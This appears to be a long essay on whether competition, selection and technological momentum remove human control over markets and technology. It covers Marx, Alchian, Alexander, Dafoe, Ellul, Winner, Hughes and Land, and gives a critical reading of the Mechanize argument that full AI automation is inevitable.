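### Whose preferences a market serves

Even when every condition of the welfare theorem holds, a market responds only to preferences that people can pay to satisfy. Smith called such preferences "effectual demand". He wrote that a very poor man might like a coach and six horses, but nobody will ever bring one to market for him.

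The same is true of necessities. Suppose a town under siege has one loaf left. A rich household will pay 5 shillings to feed it to a dog, while a poor family that needs it for a child has only 1 shilling. The rich household buys the loaf for its dog, and this outcome is Pareto efficient because giving the loaf to the child would make the rich household worse off.

Arrow stated explicitly that the theorem gives people no reason to accept what a market produces unless they also accept the distribution of income. A second theorem shows that, under stronger conditions, a society could reach any efficient allocation by first redistributing what people own and then leaving the rest to the market. But the society would have to decide collectively to redistribute, because the market does not do so itself, and the need for redistribution would be far greater if most people lost their purchasing power.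 Redistribution among buyers and sellers would still not be enough to make a market serve everyone it affects, because that includes people who live downwind of a factory and may buy nothing from it, and people not yet born, who cannot buy anything.

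## Comply or be replaced: competition as selection among firms and states

The competition that lowers the price of black cloth also limits how its sellers can behave. A master tailor who gives his journeymen shorter hours than other masters must charge more or earn less. Nobody orders him to lengthen the hours, but he may lose his shop if customers care only about price. According to the selection account, people remain free to choose, but unprofitable practices become less common as the businesses that keep them shrink.

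### Marx on coercion without a coercer

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx described competition as imposing "external coercive laws" on each capitalist. He cited an 1863 petition from 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons. The firms employed children for long hours and deplored the practice, but they wrote that no agreement among manufacturers could end it, so they asked for a law. Schelling's hockey players were in much the same position a century later.

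Marx explained the spread of machinery in a similar way. In his example, manufacturers make 12 articles a day and sell them at a shilling (12 pence) each. One of them finds a method that doubles his output, which reduces the value of each of his articles, as Marx reckoned it from labour time, to ninepence. He sells them at tenpence, undercutting his competitors while still making an extra penny on each. The others must copy him or lose their customers. Once they have all done so, the extra profit disappears and no manufacturer has the lasting advantage he wanted, but customers benefit from lower prices.

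### Selection without foresight

The argument does not require firms to know what they are doing, as Marx's manufacturer does. Armen Alchian, an American economist, pointed out in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot simply maximise profit, because each choice could have many results. The firms that remain are those that made enough money to continue, whatever the reasons for their choices.

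He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be after a few hours, even though none of them planned to end up there. If someone moves the stations to another road, the observer should change the prediction, even though the travellers know no more than before.

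In Alchian's account, the practices that win may not be the best ones. A firm survives if it makes a profit, which it may do by luck, especially when conditions are very uncertain. Other firms then imitate it without knowing which of its habits mattered. A practice also can't spread if nobody has tried it, so a whole industry may settle on methods that are merely the best of those its members happened to test.

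### What people give up to compete

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, gave the account its best-known popular form in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), named after a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In one example, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their free time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Rats that give up art to search for food then survive slightly more often, and after enough generations no rat makes art, yet the rats are as hungry as they were before any of them gave it up.

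Alexander generalised this to any contest in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something else they value. He listed four things that keep them from sacrificing everything. Resources may be plentiful for a while; bodies have limits, so a starved worker produces little; firms have to satisfy customers and workers to some extent; and people can coordinate, usually through governments. He feared that technology would weaken the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to offer conditions that pickers will accept, but only until a machine can pick the beans.

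The essay treats two mechanisms as one. Some of its examples, such as arms races, are collective action problems, while the rats are a case of selection, which would work even if no rat thought about its rivals. The difference affects how much kindness can help. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, Nintil's blog reply, calls Alexander too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when 95% would be more realistic.

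Suppose this means that people give others' gains a twentieth of the weight they give their own. In the helmet game, a team that puts on helmets loses 1 point and its opponents gain 3, so the team would have to give its opponents' points more than a third of the weight of its own, far more than a twentieth. But if a factory owner could spend £1,000 on a filter that saves each of 1,000 neighbours £50, the owner would value their total saving of £50,000 at £2,500 and buy the filter. A little kindness can therefore solve problems in which a cheap precaution helps many people. It is less effective against selection, because the filter costs the same whatever the owner's motives. If rivals without filters can undercut the factory, it will still lose market share.

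### Rivalry between societies

Christopher Bertram, a political philosopher, applied the argument to whole societies in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* (1990). G. A. Cohen had defended Marx's view that humanity's productive power tends to grow throughout history, on the grounds that people are rational and want to escape scarcity. Critics objected that the people who would gain from a better method often have no power to introduce it, while those in power may profit from the old one. Bertram answered that a society whose institutions hold back production becomes weaker than its rivals, which may conquer it or frighten it into reform. Productive power can then grow even where no ruling class wants that growth for its own sake.

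Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, developed this idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He defended determinism as a valuable perspective, although historians and sociologists of technology by then mostly used the word as an insult. He also separated the claims it covers, and described several of them in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

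| Claim | Why people lose control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technological politics | Designers build their own aims into things that others must use | Straight boulevards in Paris helped cavalry reach riots |
| Technological momentum | Past investment makes a change of direction expensive | Spread-out American cities are hard to convert for pedestrians |
| Unintended consequences | New inventions have effects that nobody foresaw | Refrigerants damaged the ozone layer |
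| Military-economic adaptationism | Groups that refuse a useful technology lose ground to groups that adopt it | Japan industrialised after American warships arrived |

Some of these claims could be true and others false. In technological politics, the designers remain in control, and momentum resembles lock-in. Only adaptationism implies that different societies will end up with similar technology regardless of their preferences.

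### Large scales and small ones

Dafoe's opponents, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about and found people arguing over rival designs, following dead ends and making choices. They concluded that the bicycle, for instance, could have turned out differently. Scholars who compared societies over centuries found regular trends instead. Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions tended to follow their methods, and argued that each group could be right at its own scale.

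He compared them to scientists studying water. Some explain ripples by the wind, and others by thrown stones. Another scientist reports that the water is highest when the moon is overhead but cannot explain how the moon raises it. The others would be wrong to dismiss this pattern just because they see no effect of the moon in the ripples, though they can fairly ask for a mechanism.

A long trend is weak evidence for selection, because people may have wanted the result. Vehicles have become faster, for example, and most travellers like to arrive sooner. Cases in which a society tried to refuse a change are a better test. Dafoe acknowledged that trends were not enough and looked for such a case.

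### How military-economic adaptationism works

In Dafoe's theory, a way of life has to pass tests at several levels, and each level restricts what can last at the levels below. A few people can adopt almost any practice, but they need resources to keep it going or spread it, so it has to survive economic competition. The society that follows it may also have to withstand armed rivals, and Dafoe's thesis adds that the society must not destroy the environment it depends on. The historian Lynn White had written that a technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that military and economic competition forces people through it.

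His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They put samurai at the top of society, limited contact with foreigners, and gathered the gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe's claim that the Japanese forgot how to make them goes too far, since the historian David Howell has shown that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals. Even so, the country could not match the steam warships that Commodore Matthew Perry brought from the United States in 1853. Perry demanded trade and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years a new government took power, then imported Western industry and weapons as fast as it could.

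Japan's case shows that the mechanism can work, but also that a society may escape it for a long time. Japan is a group of islands, as Dafoe's interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out, and a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less time. Dafoe chose Japan because the pressure was so obvious, and he conceded that few cases are as clear-cut.

Dafoe also used the British electricity supply as an example, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long had many small local power systems, which suited its tradition of local government, but it replaced them with a national grid because they cost too much. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament created a board to build the grid in 1926, and much of it was working by the mid-1930s. Economic pressure therefore seems to have caused most of the change before the war began.

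Selection between countries could undo some of the accidents in Arthur's model. If one country settles on a worse technology than its rival, it may have to switch or fall behind. For this reason, Dafoe thinks people often overstate path dependence. But this correction requires a rival that settled on a different technology, and there is none when the whole world shares a standard.

Governments usually adapt before they are conquered. They try to foresee what would happen if they fell behind, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to find faults without crashing a plane. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. It makes his theory harder to test, because a critic can always say that a government armed itself out of love of national greatness rather than in response to foreign pressure. But if foreign pressure is the real cause, governments should be more eager to adopt new technology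 when their rivals are more dangerous.

### Rivalry and the adoption of technology

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), tested something close to this. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and established industries often lobby to keep it out. In their model, a government deciding whether to let new technology in weighs the support it would lose from those industries against the risk of being too weak in a dispute with another country.

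That risk depends on how power is distributed. When one country is much stronger than another, the weaker one backs down without a fight, so technology makes the most difference between near equals. Suppose a country of average strength contests disputes only with rivals within 1 unit of its own strength. If rivals' strengths are spread evenly over 4 units, half are close enough, compared with a quarter if they are spread over 8. Governments are likely to do more to promote new technology when power is less concentrated, because more of their rivals are close to them in strength.

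Milner and Solstad compared the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated power was among states, using each state's share of six resources, such as population, military spending and steel production. When concentration was one standard deviation below its average, use of these technologies per person grew by about 5.6% a year, compared with 4.26% at average concentration. In a study of Sweden's first railways, they also found that politicians changed policy because they worried about growing international competition.

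The result is less secure than the count of more than 80,000 observations implies, because all countries share the same concentration figure in a given year. That leaves only 188 yearly readings, and neighbouring years are much alike. Concentration also peaked after major wars, when much else was changing. The measure of power includes steel and energy use, which also reflect the spread of technology, though the results were similar when only military and population figures were used. The study supports the view that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology, but it does not show that countries which held back disappeared.

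### Competition and the internal form of states

Rivalry might also determine how states organise themselves. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe link the internal structure of states to technology and to the competitive pressure states face. "Anarchy" here means that states have no authority above them.

In medieval Europe, for example, territorial states existed alongside city-states and leagues of towns such as the Hanseatic League. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt, 1994) argues that territorial states had several advantages. Their rulers had authority over a whole territory, so they could standardise weights and measures, which helped trade, and the more orderly economy went with a greater capacity for war. They could also make promises to other rulers on behalf of everyone within their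 borders, whereas a league could not easily bind its towns. Territorial states therefore gained partly by winning battles and partly because other states preferred to deal with them.

However, the form that competition favours varies. According to *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, competition produces larger but more decentralised empires in low-density systems, and larger, more centralised states in high-density ones, if independence is valuable. The paper also questions the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that rulers taxed more heavily because they had wars to pay for. Rulers who face rivals at home have reason to collect as much as they can whether or not a foreign army threatens them. If so, domestic politics explains some of what looks like selection between states.

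### How fast selection works

Even if selection favours a practice, it may take a very long time to prevail. Suppose firms that follow the practice produce 1% of an industry's output, and their output grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. The other firms start with 99 times as much output, and this ratio falls by a factor of 1.05 ÷ 1.03 each year. The two groups produce equal amounts when (1.05 ÷ 1.03)^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05 ÷ 1.03), or about 239 years. If the followers' output grows by 20% a year instead, they catch up in about 30 years.

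| Years | Share when followers grow 5% and others 3% | Share when followers grow 20% and others 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 49.7% |
| 60 | 3.1% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 6.5% | over 99.9% |
| 239 | 50% | over 99.9% |

In the slower case, the practice has to keep its advantage for well over two centuries. Wars, new laws and new inventions would probably have changed which practices are profitable long before then. Firms without the practice also keep growing throughout, so owners could ignore it for several generations and hardly notice the difference.

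Imitation makes the practice spread much faster. If firms that follow it grow by 5% a year and the rest by 3%, but one in twenty of the rest also switches each year, the practice reaches half of the industry in about 12 years. Most of that speed comes from people deciding to switch, and they can be mistaken about what they need to do to survive.

Selection also requires that a practice be passed on. If couples in a religious sect have ten children each, but eight of the ten leave when they grow up, the sect only replaces itself. A firm that trains its staff well also has little effect on its industry if it never expands and nobody copies it.

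### Inefficient firms that survive

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition does not eliminate inferior practices quickly. Chad Syverson reports in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five in China and India. Some of the gap reflects measurement errors or differences in prices and quality, but it is too large for these to explain all of it.

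The gaps also last. Syverson reports that about 60% to 80% of a plant's advantage or disadvantage carries over from one year to the next. At 70%, about a sixth of it would remain after five years. Individual plants therefore catch up or fall back, but the industry as a whole stays unequal.

For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 management practices, such as setting targets and dealing with poor performance. Better-run firms were more productive and more likely to survive, as the selection account predicts. Yet many very badly run firms remained in business, especially where competition was weak or a family had handed control to its eldest son.

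Bloom and other colleagues reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) that giving free management advice to randomly chosen textile plants in India raised their productivity by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not known about the methods or had doubted that they would be profitable. Even well-run firms had trouble expanding because owners did not trust outsiders to manage new plants, so the number of male relatives they could put in charge limited the firms' growth. Efficiency therefore did not lead to growth, which selection among firms depends on.

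Selection is stronger where customers can easily switch suppliers. Ready-mixed concrete is too heavy to carry far, so its makers compete locally. In a 2004 study of American concrete plants, Syverson found that where local demand was denser and customers had more suppliers to choose from, plants were more productive on average and differed less in productivity.

These findings count against Alexander's claim that competition leaves businesses no choice. A firm far more efficient than its weakest surviving rival could give up part of that advantage to shorten hours or pollute less and still stay in business. The weakest firm may be unable to do so because poor management has already used up its margin. A firm's freedom therefore depends on its own position as well as its industry.

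### Whether states and long periods are different

Defenders of the selection account can argue that selection acts more abruptly on states than on firms, but location and luck also affect which states survive. A state can lose its independence in one war, while a badly run firm may lose customers slowly. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes in *State Death* (2007) that about half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. She also found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to be conquered. When a state such as Poland disappears because of its location, other states learn little about which practices to adopt. Luck also matters more among states than among firms because there are few states and thousands of firms.

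Conquest has become much rarer since 1945, and Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a great deal. He thinks it still matters, because the claim that a country is falling behind an adversary can still persuade its government to change course. But governments can be wrong about such threats, and when few states are conquered, little happens to correct them.

The reply is more convincing over very long periods, because even small advantages add up. If farming peoples had grown by just half a percentage point a year more than hunter-gatherers, they would have gone from 1% of the population to half in about 920 years. Farming took roughly 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain, so many generations of hunter-gatherers could still live as they pleased before farmers reached them. Dafoe cites evidence that the typical person became less healthy after the switch to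 farming, yet few peoples who lived on good farmland were able to remain hunter-gatherers.

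## Technology or capital as an autonomous force

In the selection account, competition can force people to adopt a practice they still dislike. Other writers think people lose even more control, because technology or capital develops by a logic of its own and people come to want whatever it can supply. The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, found versions of this idea among novelists, economists and scientists from the early nineteenth century onwards.

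Some of these versions only restate the selection account. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote that technical civilisation had gone far beyond human control. He argued that nations that cultivated science became dominant, so nations without that tradition had to take it up too, which matches Dafoe's account. A theory of autonomous technology adds something only if it names a process other than positive feedback and selection.

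### Ellul on technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1964) argued in *The Technological Society* that "technique" had become autonomous. He used the word for all the methods that people have rationally worked out to be as efficient as possible. These include machines, but he also discussed economic planning, propaganda, vocational guidance and sport.

Ellul argued that efficiency had become the only criterion for choosing between methods. In his view, once people can calculate which of two methods works better, they no longer really choose between them, just as nobody chooses whether four is larger than three. In a passage Winner quotes, Ellul called the human being "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques".

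He also held that technique is self-augmenting, meaning that it grows without anyone directing it. Many people make small improvements, and a method from one field is often useful in others. When a technique causes a problem, people look for another technique to solve it. For example, some writers proposed "thinking machines" to help people who could not keep up with the machines they already had. Combining methods could by itself speed up growth, since 10 methods form 45 possible pairs and 20 form 190.

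In his last chapter, Ellul called it vanity to pretend that anyone could check or guide the technical world. He believed people had forgotten what their efforts were for. He thought even comfort was no longer the aim, since the scientists at Los Alamos had to live in a desert because their experiments were dangerous. His foreword to the American edition was less absolute, and allowed that enough people might recognise the threat and assert their freedom.

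Self-augmentation is another name for positive feedback. Ellul's argument about efficiency would add something new, but it leaves out a step. Efficiency is output divided by input, so somebody has to decide which outputs and inputs to count. The American steam cars of 1901 burned about twice as much fuel per mile as petrol cars, but they were simple to build. Which was more efficient depended on the price of fuel and how far the owner meant to drive. Ellul's comparison with three and four applies only after people have decided what to count, and they may decide differently.

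According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, Ellul also held that technique cannot yet control its own errors. In effect, he described positive feedback with almost no negative feedback. Defenders of the market disagree with him most sharply on this point, because they expect somebody to profit by correcting such errors.

### Winner on ends that change to fit means

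Winner's own contribution was the idea of reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He argued that people's aims change within a large technical system. A wish to get about, for example, becomes a wish to own a car, which in turn requires a network of motorways. He also argued that hardly anyone in such a system takes part in the whole process of starting with an aim, choosing a tool, using it and judging the result by the original aim, although people usually suppose that they use tools this way.

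Methods of measurement can change aims too. American colleges relied on multiple-choice entrance tests that a computer could mark. Nobody had decided that writing mattered less, but the tests did not measure it, and an official of the testing organisation passed on teachers' warnings that schools would therefore stop valuing it.

Winner described five ways in which a large system can end up influencing the very things that ought to guide it.

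| What ought to guide the system | What its managers can do instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The market | Buy up suppliers, dictate prices or sign long contracts | General Motors |
| Politics | Lobby legislators and win over regulators | Standard Oil's spending against pollution laws |
| The original purpose | Find a new mission when the old one is complete | NASA after the moon landings |
| People's needs | Create new wants by advertising | Power companies promoting luxury appliances |
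| Evidence of a public need | Announce a threat or shortage that outsiders cannot easily check | The US Defense Department's warnings of weapons "gaps" |

He noted that power companies combined the last two, advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

In every row, people who stand to gain do the work. Winner accepted this and wrote that nobody was claiming the car literally drives itself. But he identified a process that the earlier accounts leave out, in which a system changes what people want. The helmet game and the first welfare theorem both take preferences as given. If a system changes them, people may stop objecting to an outcome they would once have rejected, and it is then no longer unwanted in the sense used so far.

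It is hard to say whether such people have lost control. Winner agreed with the objection that human needs have always depended on what a society could supply, and he did not call the new needs false. But he thought companies now manipulated needs far more deliberately than anyone had in the past. This is a claim about degree, which he supported with examples rather than measurements.

### Hughes on young and mature systems

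The historian Thomas Hughes argued in his theory of technological momentum that people can shape a technical system while it is young, but that the system increasingly shapes them as it matures.

Politics shaped London's early electricity supply. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counted 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies in Greater London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with a few large stations and lower costs. British engineers were as capable as American ones, but Parliament had protected local governments, which could not regulate a network that crossed their boundaries. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025), an interview with Hughes, reports that such episodes convinced him that technology is "quite tamable" rather than a juggernaut dragging society behind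 it.

In a 1969 article, Hughes illustrated the second half with the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, the company BASF learned to make ammonia under high pressure. It later used the same skills to make methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that synthetic petrol could not compete. But BASF, by then part of IG Farben, had invested heavily in the process, and in 1933 IG Farben agreed to expand production for the Nazi government in return for a guaranteed price.

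Momentum can come from material investment in factories and emotional investment in careers, according to The Society Pages. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes Hughes's view that government agencies, professional societies and educational institutions add to it. Systems can also expand for purely technical reasons. *Momentum*, a page by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, points out that electricity supply is more efficient when it serves a wide area whose users need power at different times. If homes need 100 kilowatts in the evening and 30 by day, and factories need the reverse, separate power stations would need a total capacity of 200 kilowatts, while a shared one would need only 130.

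Hughes's "momentum" is a convenient name for the combined effect of increasing returns, investments that are costly to reverse, and organisations that defend their own interests. It is not a further force. Strong enough pressure can change a mature system's direction. Hughes's example was the American car industry, which turned to smaller cars in the 1970s after petrol prices rose and Congress set fuel standards. His theory is therefore much closer to Arthur's than to Ellul's, because it holds that early choices matter and that changing course later is difficult but possible.

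### Land and the accelerationists

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, went further than Ellul, arguing that capital and machine intelligence are one process that amplifies itself. Businesses invest their profits in better machines, which raise profits and pay for even better machines. Land regarded markets as an early form of artificial intelligence because they process information about where to invest. In his view, states and traditions only slow the process.

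Land's essay "Teleoplexy" (2014) describes the result as "a monstrous reign of the tool", in which means have replaced the purposes they once served. This is Winner's reverse adaptation, but without managers carrying it out. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land wrote that what people take for the history of capitalism is really an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence. Taken literally, this would require effects to come before their causes. A more modest reading is that investors fund intelligent machines because they expect them to be profitable, and so help bring about the future they expect. But on that reading, Land has combined positive feedback with self-fulfilling expectations and described the combination as an agent with plans. His view that the process will eventually stop needing people is still distinctive. That would require machines to take over the roles that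 workers, managers and investors now play in it.

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), but used it approvingly. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises his vision as a cycle in which intelligence, energy and abundance reinforce one another. Unlike Land, Andreessen insisted that the machine serves people. He also treated regulators and sceptics as obstacles to progress and urged people not to interrupt this positive feedback, which implies that they could and that the machine is not autonomous.

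Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, bases its case on physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who then wrote as "Beff Jezos", argued that thermodynamics favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that life, capitalism and AI all continue this tendency. Such a tendency would be distinct from feedback and selection, but it is too general to explain much. A forest fire and a power station both use up energy, and a country can ban a technology without breaking any law of thermodynamics. Even if the tendency exists, that does not give people a reason to promote it.

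### "The future of AI is already written"

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, published a more careful argument in October 2025. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that people can dam for a while but that will still reach the valley floor. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and nobody chose these dependencies.
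2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention.
3. People can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute, but they cannot forgo it.
4. AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that only assists them.
5. Full automation is therefore inevitable, and people can choose only whether to hasten it.

The second and third premises rest on historical cases, such as the simultaneous invention of the telephone and the spread of nuclear weapons. The first premise is true but leaves more freedom than it seems to. If six inventions form two separate chains of three, only 20 of the 720 possible orders respect the dependencies, but people could still finish either chain first. *Technocalvinism*, a reply by Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, makes this point about computer security, where tools for attack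 need not come before tools for defence. The order could matter a great deal even if every invention eventually arrives.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with cleaning. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They add that a country that refuses AI will fall far behind, but this doesn't apply to a country that uses AI to assist its workers. The conclusion requires full automation to produce much faster growth than assisted workers would. If the difference were only two percentage points a year, selection could take centuries. Barnett and colleagues expect it to be much larger, because human effort would limit everything that assisted workers do.

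This argument combines selection with a constraint on the order in which inventions can occur. It does not depend on treating technology as an agent, despite the image of the stream.

The essay also claims that full automation is desirable because it could bring medical cures and great abundance, so people should speed it up. These claims need their own defence, because an inevitable event can still be terrible. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but argues that how an outcome comes about still matters. In Keller's view, the United States, Canada and India were all going to leave British rule, but Canada did so gradually, while India's partition displaced millions of people.

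### Whether technology can act

The historian Leo Marx objected to making technology the subject of such sentences. "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," he wrote in a 2010 essay quoted in Schneider's *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"*. Others had made similar complaints. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) recounts that the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay by Ellul but said that it turned technology into Frankenstein's monster. In *Technology and History*, the historian Melvin Kranzberg (1986) called it an intellectual cliché to say that people pursue technology for its own sake.

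Winner replied that he was describing how large groups of people and machines behave, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking". A group can behave unlike any of its members. A traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, but the jam can still be explained by what the drivers do. Hughes's theory, the Mechanize essay and most of Winner's theory describe effects that can likewise be explained by what people do, but Land's invasion from the future cannot be explained that way.

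Marx also objected that talking this way relieved citizens of difficult decisions and made them feel politically powerless. Schneider adds that people who stop practising collective government get worse at it and rely on technology even more. If so, believing that technology is autonomous could help make it so. People still often talk this way. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans.

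### Whether societies can learn to coordinate

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the Mechanize essay treats humanity's present inability to act together as permanent. He wrote that humanity is not yet a very coordinated agent but is becoming more of one, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which of the possible inventions to pursue. This challenges the third premise because past failures of restraint happened among states that could not make or enforce the necessary agreements.

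Defenders of the essay can answer that better coordination has to arrive before the technology does. Kulveit himself described a race between people building tools for coordination and people building replacements for human labour. He gave no measure of how fast coordination is improving, so his objection shows that the essay's conclusion does not follow from history alone, but not that the conclusion is false.

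### Recruiting for the inevitable

The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." In Drago's view, people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. Drago compares the advertisement to Karl Marx's writing a pamphlet to start a revolution he called a law of history, and to John Calvin's preaching to win converts while teaching predestination.

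That goes too far. A person can be sure a house will sell and still hire an agent to sell it sooner. Barnett and colleagues say they want to hasten automation, and a company may also want to profit from something that would happen without it. Drago is more persuasive when he points out that AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, which suggests that those researchers' choices affect the pace of automation. If a new team brings full automation forward by a year, its members cannot excuse what happens in that year by saying automation was coming anyway.

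## Institutions and deliberate choice as what directs markets and technology

Staffordshire potters wrote in 1863 that no agreement among manufacturers could end long hours for children, and they asked for a law. In 1864 Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries. Firms still competed with one another, but a firm that sent children home earlier no longer lost business to British rivals who kept them late. According to the institutional account, people usually control markets and technology this way, by changing what competition and feedback reward.

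### The rules of the game

In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, the American economist Douglass North defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", including any constraint that people devise to shape their dealings with one another. In his Nobel lecture, North (1993) described institutions as a society's incentive structure. He argued that people will organise to be pirates where the rules reward piracy, and will set up firms where the rules reward production. North's question was who sets those rules. In Alchian's example, where travellers end up on whichever road has petrol stations, this corresponds to asking who decides where the stations go.

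In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2015) used this view to criticise theories in which capitalism follows its own laws. Their main target was the economist Thomas Piketty, who had stressed the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate. If a fortune earns 5% a year, incomes grow by 2% and the owner reinvests everything, the fortune doubles relative to incomes in about 24 years. Acemoglu and Robinson found that this gap did not explain past changes in the income share of the rich. They also noted that the richest 1%'s share of income fell in both Sweden and South Africa for much of the twentieth century, but that South African law meanwhile barred black workers from many skilled jobs.

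The comparison shows how much a general law can miss, although the failure of a law about inequality is little evidence about whether technology has laws of its own. Piketty also gave politics a large role in his history. According to Acemoglu and Robinson's *Political Institutions and Comparative Development* (2015), a society's economic institutions result from collective choices, which depend on how its political institutions distribute power. A choice attributed to society may therefore have been made by a few people for everyone else.

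### Who picks the direction

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the direction of technology depends on whose vision prevails, and that people with status can persuade others to follow a bad one. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal without locks, convinced an international congress in Paris in 1879 that he could do the same in Panama. An engineer had proposed a canal with locks and an artificial lake, much like the one Americans later completed. Lesseps's company collapsed after some 20,000 workers had died.

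Their larger case is the Industrial Revolution. British wages hardly rose during the first decades of the factories, even as output grew. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later improvement to unions, wider voting rights and technologies such as railways, which created new kinds of work. The economic historian Robert Allen's explanation also fits this timing but doesn't rely on power. He argues that the new machinery needed a great deal of investment, so profits had to rise before wages could.

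Users also help to decide what a technology becomes. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described how different groups had seen the high-wheeled bicycle. Athletic young men valued it as fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it unsafe. When John Dunlop introduced air tyres in 1888 to reduce vibration, racing cyclists, who were not bothered by vibration, laughed at them. They accepted the tyres as a way to go faster after riders using them began to win races. People decided which problems mattered, a step missing from Ellul's argument about efficiency. But the tyres' speed did not depend on anyone's decision, and it limited what the groups could settle on.

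Schneier and Sanders make a similar argument about AI in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. An AI assistant could let a doctor spend more time with each patient, or the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. They also cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data using public computers. Apertus shows that public institutions can build such a model, but not that they can attract users away from commercial ones. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies and investors actively create the market for AI by investing in one another and influencing governments. It counts claims of inevitability among the "decoys" that distract critics from this.

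### How a lead in research reinforces itself

Even a powerful government might fail to redirect a technology that already has a large lead. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models when it could succeed. The model uses the theory of directed technical change, which explains how prices, policy and past research determine which kinds of technology people invent.

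In the model, an economy uses a "dirty" input, such as energy from fossil fuels, and a "clean" one that can replace it. In each period, scientists choose whether to improve the machines that produce the dirty input or those that produce the clean one. A successful scientist makes a machine better by a fixed percentage and earns a monopoly profit from it for one period.

Past knowledge, prices and market size determine which sector's research is more profitable. Past knowledge favours the more advanced sector, because improving a good machine by 10% adds more than improving a poor one by 10%. Prices favour the less advanced sector, because its product is scarcer and so sells for more. If buyers can easily replace one sector's product with the other's, market size favours the advanced sector, because production shifts to its cheaper product.

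Let *r* be the productivity of clean machines divided by that of dirty ones. If scientists are equally likely to succeed on either side, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

(1/*r*) × *r*^((1 − α)(ε − 1)) × *r* = *r*^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

The three factors on the left are the effects of price, market size and past knowledge. α is the share of machines in production costs, and ε measures how readily buyers switch. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the clean input cuts its relative sales by about 3%. Acemoglu and colleagues set α at 1/3 and tried two values for ε. With the lower value, 3, the exponent is 4/3.

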